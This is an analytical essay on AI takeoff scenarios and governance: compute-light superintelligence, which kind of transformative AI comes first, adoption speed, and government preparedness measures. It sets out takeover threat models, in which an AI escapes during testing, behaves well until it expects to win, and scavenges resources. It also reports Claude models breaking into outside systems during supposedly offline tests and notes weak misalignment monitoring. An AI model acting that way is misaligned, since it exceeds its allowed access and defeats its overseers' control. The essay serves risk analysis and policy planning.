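Recent work in mathematics challenges Byrnes's first premise. Fortune (2026) reported in July that AI had solved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. In a discussion of *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, which he published that month, Byrnes described results like this as small additions to what people already know. Mathematicians can soon follow them using existing textbooks. AlphaZero, by contrast, surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in training runs of about three days.

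He remains confident that language models could not invent technology centuries ahead of ours. He leans towards thinking that they could not wipe out humanity either, but he is less sure and wants much more work on that risk. He admits that he finds it hard to turn the limit he has in mind into predictions about what future models will fail to do. This is a serious weakness because so much depends on the premise that this limit exists, and AI could keep solving famous problems without providing evidence against it.

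### Precautions that would weaken

If Byrnes is right, chip controls would do very little. Ten H100s are cheap by the standards of AI research and almost impossible to track, and he thinks knowing where the giant data centres are would help governments only marginally. The system would fall below the legal thresholds for computing power by a factor of 500 in Europe and 5,000 in California and New York. A threshold low enough to catch it would also catch many harmless projects, and finding every group with ten chips would require surveillance that most people would resist.

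Compute controls face a slower version of this problem even without a new method. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take about 2 × 10^22 in six years. Byrnes thinks the true rate is lower but expects the same fall to happen all at once.

Developers could learn less from earlier models, because the new AI would not get its abilities or habits from human writing. They also could not count on the new AI to help make itself safe. Byrnes thinks that by the time it could do useful safety research, inventing superintelligence would be a much easier task for it. Shah and colleagues hope to use AI to speed up safety work, but if Byrnes is right, the period in which they could do so would be too short to matter.

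Gradual progress would also give little warning. Until the final two years or less, the method would look like many other obscure research topics, with a few enthusiasts and perhaps some minor commercial uses.

Testing before release protects the public only if the developer releases the system. Language-model companies need revenue to pay for data centres, but a group using ten chips would not, and its engineers would have more reason to improve the system than to sell it. A superintelligence could escape while they were still studying its abilities. Tests would also be less reliable on an AI that kept learning, because it might lack a dangerous skill when tested and learn it a week later.

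These precautions would work much better in Greenblatt's scenario. If an inefficient early version ran on large clusters for a year or more, regulators could detect it, researchers could study it, and companies could test it. The possibility that Byrnes is right is therefore a reason to supplement these precautions rather than abandon them.

### Planning for a method nobody has found

Dileep George, who works on brain-inspired AI at Google DeepMind, agrees with Byrnes about much of the science. He has compared language models to airships, and researchers like himself to the Wright brothers. But he said in an interview that AI will develop gradually, so people can notice problems and adapt. Byrnes answered in a long open reply, written before *Foom & Doom 1*.

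The reply is that progress can be gradual without giving gradual warning. George's algorithms are already improving, but hardly any politicians, or even AI researchers, are paying attention. They would start only when the algorithms clearly beat language models, and real danger might follow within a couple of years or immediately. The data centres, software and trained engineers that took a decade to assemble for today's AI would already be available for the new method.

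Byrnes also argues that AI could become more dangerous without causing more problems along the way. Coup plotters wait until they expect to win, so countries do not usually see a series of increasingly strong attempts before one succeeds. An AI that wanted power would have the same reason to behave well until it expected to win. Even if researchers could learn by trial and error, making AI safe might take longer than making it capable.

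These arguments show that George's gradual development does not guarantee time to react. They hold even if the method is decades away, since people routinely plan 25 years ahead for retirement and climate change. But they don't show that anyone can do useful work now on a system nobody has designed. For that, Byrnes suggests studying the brain. He thinks that innate drives such as hunger, curiosity and affection come mainly from the hypothalamus and brainstem, and that researchers can investigate these without learning how the cortex works. He asked George to first help find out how to give an AI good motives, and then return to the cortex.

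This programme would lose much of its value if the new method were not like a brain. Greenblatt doubts that the method would be brain-like, even if something very different replaces language models. Other early work depends less on whether it is, such as designing secure procedures for testing an unfamiliar AI or studying how any system trained on rewards develops goals its designers didn't intend.

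**Stronger public defences** depend even less on the method or on who finds it. Byrnes imagines a superintelligence that steals money, breaks into most of the world's computers, and pays or tricks people into releasing new diseases. Secure software and better protection against epidemics would make each step harder. He doubts these defences would be enough, because a defence that stops every human and every weaker AI may not stop a much more capable AI.

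How much time such defences could gain depends partly on how long an AI would need people. One commenter argued that it would need them until it controlled power stations, mines and factories, because the electricity grid would fail within weeks without people. Byrnes replied that it could begin with one chip, a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots, and scavenge everything else. The commenter accepted that this could work, though slowly and painfully. An AI that needed people for longer would have a reason to cooperate for longer, but the coup example suggests that its cooperation would not mean people were safe.

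**Care in publishing** is the only precaution that targets the discovery itself. Byrnes thinks the dangerous progress comes from researchers who experiment with small models and post the results online, and he considers trying to regulate them a waste of time. The United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, but the algorithm spread anyway and the restrictions were ruled unconstitutional. Forethought finds moderate evidence that limits on algorithmic progress would fail without limits on compute, and in Byrnes's scenario limits on compute would fail as well.

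The remaining option is voluntary restraint. A careful group that found the method, kept it secret and was far ahead of everyone else could use its lead for testing, though Byrnes thinks this would gain months at best. Secrecy would also prevent outside researchers from checking the group's work or preparing for what it had found. Researchers could reduce this harm by publishing what they learn about an AI's motives and withholding what makes it learn efficiently, as long as they can tell the two apart.

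## AI that changes the economy or public reasoning first

Weaker AI might change society a great deal before superintelligence arrives, unlike in Byrnes's scenario, where the world looks much as it does today until shortly before then. The government that has to deal with the first AGI might already be coping with mass unemployment, relying on AI for most of what it knows, or losing power to the companies it is trying to regulate.

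Forethought, a research group, argued in December 2025 that knowing which of AI's effects will come first is at least as useful for planning as knowing when they will come. It published the argument as *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) and sent it out as a newsletter titled *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*

### Three paths

Early changes to the economy or public reasoning affect who holds power, what people think of AI and what tools people have when later problems arrive. Forethought illustrates this with three hypothetical paths that differ in what happens before an *intelligence explosion*, a rapid rise in AI's abilities once it takes over AI research.

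Forethought describes a path it calls a **silent intelligence explosion**, in which AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off the explosion. AGI then arrives in a world with roughly today's governments and companies. For this path, Forethought would prioritize preparing AI to do safety research, and perhaps preparing a coordinated slowdown to lengthen the critical period. Most other problems could wait until superintelligent AI could help with them.

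In a **turbocharged economy**, AI takes on increasingly large tasks and speeds up growth in many industries. People learn by trial and error to manage agents of roughly human ability. Some people become enormously rich while many lose their jobs, and the explosion comes later. By then, AI would be a major political issue, so plans that need strong political support might become realistic. But governments might not keep up with private companies, or might stop serving their citizens. Forethought wants contingency plans for both, and wants to work out in advance how to use huge amounts of automated mental labour for good purposes.

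The third path is **epistemics first**, where "epistemics" means how people find things out and decide what to believe. AI becomes a routine part of public life and increasingly determines what information people see and trust. If this goes well, people who use the right systems will understand their situation better than anyone can today, and very large-scale cooperation may become possible. Forethought would therefore prepare more ambitious plans for cooperation and rely less on today's ways of making collective decisions. It would also study how this path could go wrong, for instance if AI assistants misled many people at once.

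An international agreement to slow AI development would face different obstacles on each path. On the first, diplomats would have to finish it before the breakthrough, when most voters would see little reason for it. On the second, voters might demand an agreement that their weakened governments could not enforce. On the third, negotiators might have excellent forecasts, or they might all rely on the same AI assistant and get bad advice from it.

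Forethought suspects that changes in reasoning and decision-making will come early, though it is more confident that the order of changes matters than that it has predicted the order correctly. It also thinks people could influence the order. Funders could pay for tools that help people forecast and cooperate, so that they are in use before any explosion begins. It is hard to choose tools that do not also speed up AI research, because a system that helps a government plan could also help an AI company plan.

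### Two reasons to start with early changes

One reason is that only people alive before the first big change can prepare for it, while those who live through it can prepare for later problems. By then, more people will be paying attention to AI, and automated researchers may produce far more analysis than a few people can today.

This argument is good for problems that mostly require thought, but weaker for preparations that take years however good the analysis is, such as building a network to detect new diseases or persuading several governments to cooperate. It also assumes that people will have time later. If an intelligence explosion began inside one company next year, they might have only weeks.

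Forethought's other reason is that early changes are easier to predict than late ones. That is probably true, but the record of predicting early changes is poor. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published the forecast *What 2026 looks like*. According to a guide in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, its technical predictions were remarkably accurate, but its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo has conceded. Forethought itself quotes an optimistic 1991 paper on hypertext (text that links documents to one another), which suggested that matching the reach of the telephone or television would take "a long time, perhaps never". The World Wide Web, which is built on hypertext, opened to the public that year.

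### The case for concentrating on the sudden path

Someone could accept both reasons and still work only on the silent path, because the stakes there are highest and few other people would be preparing for it. Suppose the silent path has a 20 per cent chance and the gradual paths together have 80 per cent. Work that helps only on the silent path is then better if it would do more than four times as much good there as other work would do on the gradual paths. That may not be hard to achieve if the work affects whether humanity survives. The silent path is also easier to plan for, because so little changes before AGI arrives.

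Forethought does not think concentrating on the silent path is clearly wrong, but it finds the case for doing so unconvincing. It sees opportunities on the other paths too, and thinks people are often badly placed to help on the silent one. That last point is a subjective judgement, based on a feeling that the proposed measures are underwhelming. Forethought also suspects that the silent path gets too much attention because it is easy to picture.

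Its main objection is that the path is unlikely because technology rarely advances in large jumps, so AI should become good enough to change the world before it becomes AGI. But the world may not have time to change even if progress is smooth. Suppose AI improves without jumps and takes two years to go from transforming an industry to taking over AI research, while industries take ten years to adopt it at a steady pace. The explosion would then begin when adoption was only a fifth complete.

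A lot therefore depends on how fast people adopt AI. Forethought points out that smartphones, navigation apps and automated translation went from niche to very common in less than a decade, and that about a billion people used chatbots every week three years after ChatGPT's launch. Companies can also add AI to services that people already use, as email providers did with spam filters. Some tools need very few direct users to reach many people. Journalists could consult an automated forecaster and pass on its results, much as weather reports pass on satellite data. These examples make an early change in public reasoning more plausible than an early change in the whole economy, because people can start trusting an AI's forecasts without first rebuilding factories.

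### Questions that can wait

In *Which questions can't we punt?* (2026), Forethought researchers apply the same reasoning to their own field, AI strategy. They argue that AI will eventually give people far more capacity to study it, so researchers should now focus on questions that need answers before then. They put the cutoff a month or two after this capacity reaches 100 times today's level, which they guess will take about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15.

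Under this rule, researchers could put off designing laws for life alongside superintelligent agents, deciding how to divide up galaxies, and working out exactly which aims would lead a misaligned AI to accept a deal. They should work now on whether AI could seek power before it is superintelligent, which of society's checks and balances will fail as AI takes on more work, and how the law should treat weaker AI agents. They would still make a quick first attempt at most of the postponed questions and start early on some basic conceptual questions that may need years of thought.

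Ord, commenting on the proposal, agreed that timing matters but thought it should reduce the effort spent on late questions without ruling them out. Let V be a question's importance, w the work people do on it, and q the chance that AI will not do the work in time. If each doubling of work adds the same amount of value, the expected value is proportional to

q × V × ln(w)

An extra unit of work on a question is then worth about qV/w. Researchers get the most from their time when this value is the same for every question, so w should be proportional to qV. A question with a 50 per cent chance of being answered later by AI should get half as much work as an equally important one that cannot wait, and a question with a 90 per cent chance should get a tenth as much.

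Ord doubted that anyone could often be more than 90 per cent sure that AI would help answer a question before the answer was needed. AI might improve at engineering long before it improves at philosophy, outside researchers might not have access to the best systems, or people might need an answer sooner than expected. A Forethought researcher replied that such confidence can be reasonable. Before the industrial revolution, people could safely have predicted that humanity would have much more capacity to think about space before anyone reached the Moon. This comparison works better for gradual change than for an intelligence explosion inside one company, which might use its AI to build better AI and leave the strategic questions unanswered.

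### AI as a normal technology

Forethought's paths all assume that AI will transform society fairly soon. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University expect this to take decades. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compared AI to electricity, which changed almost everything, but slowly.

*AI as Normal Technology* separates methods, applications and adoption. A method is a technical advance such as the language model, and an application is a product that makes it useful, such as a program that helps people write code. In adoption, people first learn to use the product, and then organisations and laws change to take advantage of it. Narayanan, in slides with the same title, gives the example of individuals making simple apps with AI, followed by software becoming highly personalised.

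Each stage has its own limits on speed, so faster progress in methods does little to speed up the others. American air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the harm from the delay is obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* guide, published in September 2025, also warns against confusing a product's release with its adoption. OpenAI could offer reasoning models to hundreds of millions of people at once, but almost a year later fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day.

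Narayanan and Kapoor say that people should not become more sympathetic to their view when a new model disappoints, or less sympathetic when there is a breakthrough. They don't think self-improving AI would change this, because it could not remove obstacles outside the AI. But they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if self-improvement succeeds.

### The rebuttal

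The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replied in 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that the boldest users determine the speed of adoption. A hospital may spend years choosing a system to detect sepsis, but a doctor can just open a chatbot. The reply cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year.

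Such figures depend heavily on what the surveys count. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent the year before.

The AI Futures Project's better argument is that the users who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces, so it doesn't depend on doctors or lawyers adopting AI quickly. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own products. If they automate their research, they could reach superintelligence while most of the economy is still learning to use chatbots. They could then use superintelligence to overcome obstacles elsewhere.

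The two sides also disagree about how much the need for real-world trials will slow AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how many trials companies could run on real roads. The AI Futures Project attributes the slow pace to AI's inefficient learning and expects future systems to need fewer trials.

In November 2025 the two groups published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", which would do virtually everything people can do as well as top humans, but faster and cheaper. They also agreed that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade, the normal-technology view would have failed. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect this, because they think AI can become that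 capable only through long use in the real world. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

So this dispute depends less on how many doctors use chatbots than on **whether a company could build AGI without first deploying AI throughout the economy**. If it could, slow adoption and an intelligence explosion are compatible, and together they would produce Forethought's silent path. This combination is consistent as long as AI research depends less on the outside world than other work does, although Narayanan and Kapoor warn that mixing the two views risks inconsistency.

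### What the evidence of 2026 settles

Adoption is far from complete. About a quarter of US businesses, but more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms, use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 per cent of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent use it daily.

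These figures fit what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted about adoption, and they count against the idea that a turbocharged economy has already arrived. They are much weaker evidence about what comes next, partly because adoption would also be low in the years before a silent explosion. A count of businesses gives a small shop the same weight as a large bank, and the few AI companies whose research might start an explosion hardly affect it. The count also leaves out people who ask a chatbot about politics or medicine at home, and this omission matters most for the path where public reasoning changes first.

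AI could be dangerous even if organisations adopt it slowly. The journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They say Thompson accepts that economic effects have been slow, citing average growth and unemployment below 5 per cent, but still fears AI's use in cyberattacks and biological weapons. They agree that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, but they would strengthen society's defences rather than restrict AI companies.

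AI adoption has been gradual, but abilities have risen faster than most people expected. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Experienced forecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 per cent by September.

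Planners therefore shouldn't count on expert forecasts to give them much warning of new abilities. But Narayanan and Kapoor predicted slow effects, not slow progress, so these results don't refute them. In the joint statement, they had agreed that AI might match or beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028. The statement was too cautious about scientific discovery. Both groups expected that AI would be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, yet it has already solved the Jacobian conjecture.

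Todd's revenue figures are harder to reconcile with the normal-technology view. Forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. However, revenue doesn't measure how much AI has changed customers' work, and a minority of heavy users may account for much of the revenue.

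The AI Futures Project has shortened its forecasts. At the time of the joint statement, its three signatories gave even odds of strong AGI by 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the forecasters thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development substantially. This is a different milestone from strong AGI, and the forecast rests mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. If the forecast is right, automated AI research will arrive while most American businesses are not using AI.

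AI abilities are ahead of forecasts and adoption is well short of complete, which makes the silent path somewhat more likely relative to a turbocharged economy. But fewer people would be taken by surprise than the path's name suggests, because the European Union, California and New York have already passed laws on advanced AI. Those laws also weaken the claim that hardly anyone is preparing.

### How the order changes the value of precautions

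If change is broad and early, rules for weaker AI become more valuable. Courts will need to decide who pays when an agent causes harm, and markets full of agents will need identity checks and circuit breakers like those Tomašev and colleagues propose. Ways to measure whether an AI adviser is trustworthy will help most if they are ready before millions of people depend on one. Protections against a small group taking control of government also matter more, because the group could use its early wealth to shape what follows. Accident reports and pre-release tests work well on this path, since companies release many products and regulators can learn from the failures.

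If change is sudden, most of those measures will come too late or apply to the wrong systems. Tests before release would miss a model that its developer kept private, so reports on internal use, like the summaries New York will require, become much more important. Plans for using AI in safety research and agreements on when and how to slow down also become much more important. Although a government can correct its liability rules after seeing how agents misbehave, it needs to start negotiating a slowdown before the explosion begins, because it can't expect to finish in time if it starts later.

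Some precautions are useful whether AI causes an intelligence explosion or gradual change. The signatories of the Asterisk statement disagree about whether an intelligence explosion will happen, but they all want governments to watch for a secret one, and they want information about new abilities and safety incidents to reach people outside the companies quickly. That information would also help regulators manage gradual change. Better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases are worth having in both cases, and also if someone discovers a new method of building AI.

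## Low-cost preparation and whether it is enough

Governments can collect information about new AI systems, and hire people who understand it, without first deciding whether change will be gradual or sudden. Winter and Bullock, of the research group Institute for Law & AI, argue in *Radical Optionality* (2026) that governments should do this on a very large scale. They want governments to hold off on strict regulation for now while building up the staff, information and legal powers to regulate well if the need becomes clear.

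The radical part of Winter and Bullock's proposal is that governments should put almost unlimited money, effort and political capital into preparation, because even a 5 per cent chance of making the arrival of transformative AI go better would be worth many times what they put in. Taxpayers would pay for most of this and AI companies for very little. The argument works better for money than for political capital. By Winter and Bullock's own count, only 27 bills passed by Congress became law in 2023, so campaigning for one of their measures may use up the attention that another needs.

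### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on five assumptions, the first four from the April 2026 essay and the fifth from an undated web preview of Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality*.

1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI within about ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how society should best handle them.
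3. A technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the AI exists.
5. The benefits will probably outweigh the risks, especially with sensible governance.

Most of the case for urgency comes from the fourth. If a government could recruit scarce experts and set up secure testing in a few weeks, it would lose little by waiting.

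The advice to avoid strict rules in the meantime depends on the fifth assumption. The other half of the plan does not, because someone who expects AI to do more harm than good has at least as much reason to want a well-informed government. The April essay supports the advice with a weaker claim, that new technologies have usually, though not always, benefited society in the long run. Winter and Bullock tell readers who disagree to support the preparations anyway and keep campaigning for stricter rules.

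### Between the market and early rules

Some libertarian writers want governments only to enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards. Winter and Bullock have some sympathy with this view because they think overregulation of nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, as people kept breathing air polluted by other fuels. But hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons, and transformative AI might matter as much to armed forces as nuclear fission did. So they suspect that people who want no new rules tacitly doubt that AI will become very capable. Even if a group of companies wrote excellent safety standards for itself, it could not force a reckless member to obey them.

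Winter and Bullock also reject strict rules made early. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to anticipate the problems of home taping, but the personal computer soon made most of the law obsolete. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading reasoning model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

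These examples are evidence against rules that depend on details of a technology, but weaker evidence against a general rule, such as a duty to show that any AI is safe before building it. Winter and Bullock oppose such a duty for other reasons. They expect research to continue in authoritarian countries and point out that powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. They add that bans have no realistic chance of becoming law soon in the United States or Europe.

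Their nuclear comparison can also support earlier action than they want. They say it would have been foolish to write detailed rules for nuclear weapons before anyone was developing them, but that regulation becomes necessary once work on such a technology is under way. Several companies are openly trying to build AGI now.

### The measures

Winter and Bullock distinguish *transparency requirements*, which make a company publish information, from *reporting requirements*, which make it give information to a government office. Publication lets academics and campaigners check the company's account, while confidential reports can include trade secrets. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule for the most advanced models, covering areas such as safety tests and the protection of model weights. In practice, about five companies would each have had to send an email every few months.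 None objected to the basic idea, but the government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it. Once reporting worked, Winter and Bullock would add outside audits.

Companies choose what to put in their reports, so **whistleblower protection** gives governments a second source of information. California's SB 53 protects only employees whose job involves catastrophic risk. Winter and Bullock support a federal bill that would also protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger when nobody has broken a law. This could matter for models like Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. A company that released a similar model without warning would probably not have broken any law.

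**Updatable definitions** would let an agency decide, and later revise, which models count as "frontier" without a new law. The European AI Act allows this only in part, because legislators wrote into the law that it regulates models. It is already unclear when a modified model counts as a new one, and an agency with powers over models might have no power over a group of agents.

For testing, Winter and Bullock propose giving the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation a firm legal basis, more money and a wider role. Hiring is the main obstacle, since AI companies may pay many times a government salary. Britain's AI Security Institute gets roughly ten times the American centre's funding, which Winter and Bullock still consider far too little. They also suggest a reserve of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency.

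They also want detailed federal standards for the security of model weights and algorithmic secrets. Companies could ignore these standards, but might lose government contracts if they did. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a model can delay its release, but the delay achieves much less if a foreign government has already stolen the weights.

Finally, they want Congress to leave state AI laws alone until it has laws to replace them. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The ban would have taken away existing options without replacing them.

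### Resilience and rehearsal

Teaching regulators about AI doesn't make a power grid harder to attack, but two other plans from 2026 pay more attention to surviving trouble. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, starts from the danger of a race between states. Leaders who believe that the first country with AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage may take desperate risks to get it or to stop a rival. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. A country that expects to survive a rival's lead has less reason to panic about it, which resembles the reasoning behind Cold War deterrence.

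Like radical optionality, AGI Rideout tries to keep decision-makers' options open whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it. But countering new weapons may cost far more than collecting reports. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances between rivals. That might remove more of the danger, but it requires the rival's cooperation, whereas a country can strengthen its own defences alone.

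The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) is about "no-regrets" actions and grew out of a meeting of about 80 people at the US Capitol in September 2025. Its six policy options, which participants do not necessarily endorse, overlap heavily with Winter and Bullock's. They include government testing, channels for companies to report incidents, and definitions based on abilities such as automating research. The report also suggests war games and a coordination centre for AI risk, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. Participants thought officials should gain experience of such problems before a crisis.

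Experience from exercises supports this. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on a RAND exercise about a fictional robot insurgency. Participants prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, sturdier infrastructure, and a detailed response plan, all of which a government would need beforehand. An exercise can expose gaps in preparation, such as officials not knowing whom to call, but it can't show that a real crisis will resemble the fictional one.

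"No regrets" is a slight exaggeration. Winter and Bullock admit that most of their measures would be redundant if progress stalled, and a testing office that hires 50 experts takes them away from other work.

### How the measures fare if AI changes form

In the table, a measure "holds" if it would still achieve most of its purpose, is "weakened" if it would miss a large part of the problem, and "fails" if it would achieve almost nothing.

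| Measure | Long reasoning at run time | Many agents | Successor paradigm | Low-compute system | Broad early change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting by developers | **Weakened:** they may not know how long customers run a model | **Weakened:** each sees only its own agents | **Holds:** a known company can report on any method | **Fails:** a small group would probably have no duty to report | **Holds:** many products provide many incidents to learn from |
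| Whistleblower protection | **Holds:** staff see what a model does with more computing | **Weakened:** no employee sees the whole network | **Holds:** its builders see the danger first | **Weakened:** a tiny group may contain no dissenter | **Weakened:** many harms arise among customers |
| Updatable definitions | **Holds:** an agency can add tests of ability | **Weakened:** the law may cover only models | **Holds:** an agency can change its criteria | **Fails:** a definition doesn't help anyone find ten chips | **Holds:** an agency can respond to new uses |
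| Testing capacity | **Weakened:** results depend on the testers' computing budget | **Weakened:** there are too many groups to test | **Weakened:** testers must recalibrate their tests | **Fails:** the group may never submit its system | **Holds:** companies release many products to test |
| Security of weights and secrets | **Holds:** a thief also has to pay for the computing | **Weakened:** attackers can combine unguarded agents | **Holds:** a company can guard any kind of secret | **Weakened:** others may soon find the same method | **Weakened:** people cause much of the harm with AI they obtained lawfully |
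| Resilient infrastructure | **Holds:** more reasoning doesn't reopen a repaired flaw | **Holds:** a group can't use a repaired flaw either | **Holds:** repairs don't depend on how AI learns | **Weakened:** a superintelligence may find other ways in | **Weakened:** it doesn't protect jobs or public reasoning |
| Rehearsed response plans | **Holds:** officials can prepare for sudden gains in ability | **Weakened:** there may be no single system to shut down | **Weakened:** only the general parts would apply | **Weakened:** officials may have very little time | **Holds:** officials can revise plans as they learn |

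Several of these judgements are close. For example, testing might work better on groups of agents if testers concentrated on the groups that companies actually sell.

The measures work quite well for a successor to language models. Most of them depend more on who builds an AI than on how it learns, so they would still work if a company that regulators already watch developed a new method. For the same reason, none of them is fully effective against a small, unknown group.

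### The case that preparation is enough

People can support these measures without agreeing on a forecast. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, has predicted that the US government will take over the development of transformative AI in a huge emergency project. Vitalik Buterin, a cryptocurrency pioneer, wants to avoid that kind of centralised control by speeding up defensive technology. Winter and Bullock point out that a better-prepared government would run Aschenbrenner's project more competently and be less likely to need it.

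Good information can make a government's response milder as well as faster. Officials who know which model is dangerous can act against that one instead of shutting down everything, as they might if they knew only that something had gone wrong.

Preparing records for outside review has already helped a company find an incident it had missed, months before any law required it to share those records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests that should have had no internet access. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, its staff noticed a set that the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth incident from January. They then scanned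 about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Access of this kind is also spreading. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access much like an employee's. Companies grant this access voluntarily, but a government could require it at little extra cost.

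### A low risk that depends on limited ability

Outside evaluators' findings so far are less reassuring. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version suggested to them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

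The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of its report. The company could have vetoed publication but did not remove anything.

A simple model shows why the reason for a low rating matters as much as the rating. Let a be the chance that a model attempts something catastrophic, b the chance that it is able to succeed if nobody stops it, and c the chance that safeguards fail to stop it. Each chance assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Then

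risk = a × b × c

Suppose evaluators can estimate b but know very little about a and c. Since neither a nor c can be more than 1, the risk is still no higher than b. To use invented figures, if b is 0.1 per cent, the risk is low however badly the company has trained and monitored its model. If b is 50 per cent, the risk could be anywhere from near zero to 50 per cent. To show that it is low, evaluators would then need evidence that the model won't try or that safeguards will stop it, and METR found the evidence for both inadequate.

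Showing that a model won't try to undermine human control is especially hard. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says that researchers have no settled way to measure whether it might. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests.

If AI changes form, b can rise without the warning developers get from training a larger model of the same kind. Letting a system reason for longer or connecting it to other companies' agents can raise b after a company has finished its tests. If a new paradigm replaces the current one, testers might start with hardly any idea of how high b is.

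A new form could also undermine what people think they know about an AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, among other things, that experience with the company's earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in its present ones. That argument would be weak for an AI that learned differently. The report also lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Limited ability and a good record could therefore stop being reassuring at the same time.

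METR's other work suggests that evaluators are already becoming less able to measure b, even without a paradigm change. In June, before the release of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because its results looked roughly in line with the trend. Such a trend is informative only while progress stays continuous. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant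 to automating AI research were also getting harder to measure.

The reviews support both sides of the argument about preparation. Without outside evaluators, the public would have heard that the risk was low, but not how much that judgement depended on what the models could not yet do. Finding this out did not make any model safer, however.

### Options that nobody uses in time

An option to regulate is useless if the government recognises the danger too late or does not act on it. The reviews give some idea of the delay. Anthropic's report covered its models as of 15 July. METR published its review of the misalignment section 97 days after that date, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) after 113 days, on 5 November. In the second review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low but thought it plausible that the July models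 had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Four months is quick by government standards. It would leave time to respond if AI changed the economy over a decade, and perhaps if a new method took two years to become dangerous. If an intelligence explosion took weeks, the warning would come after it was over. Evaluators with continuous access could work faster and warn officials privately before publishing, but officials would still have to decide what to do, and perhaps wait for a new law.

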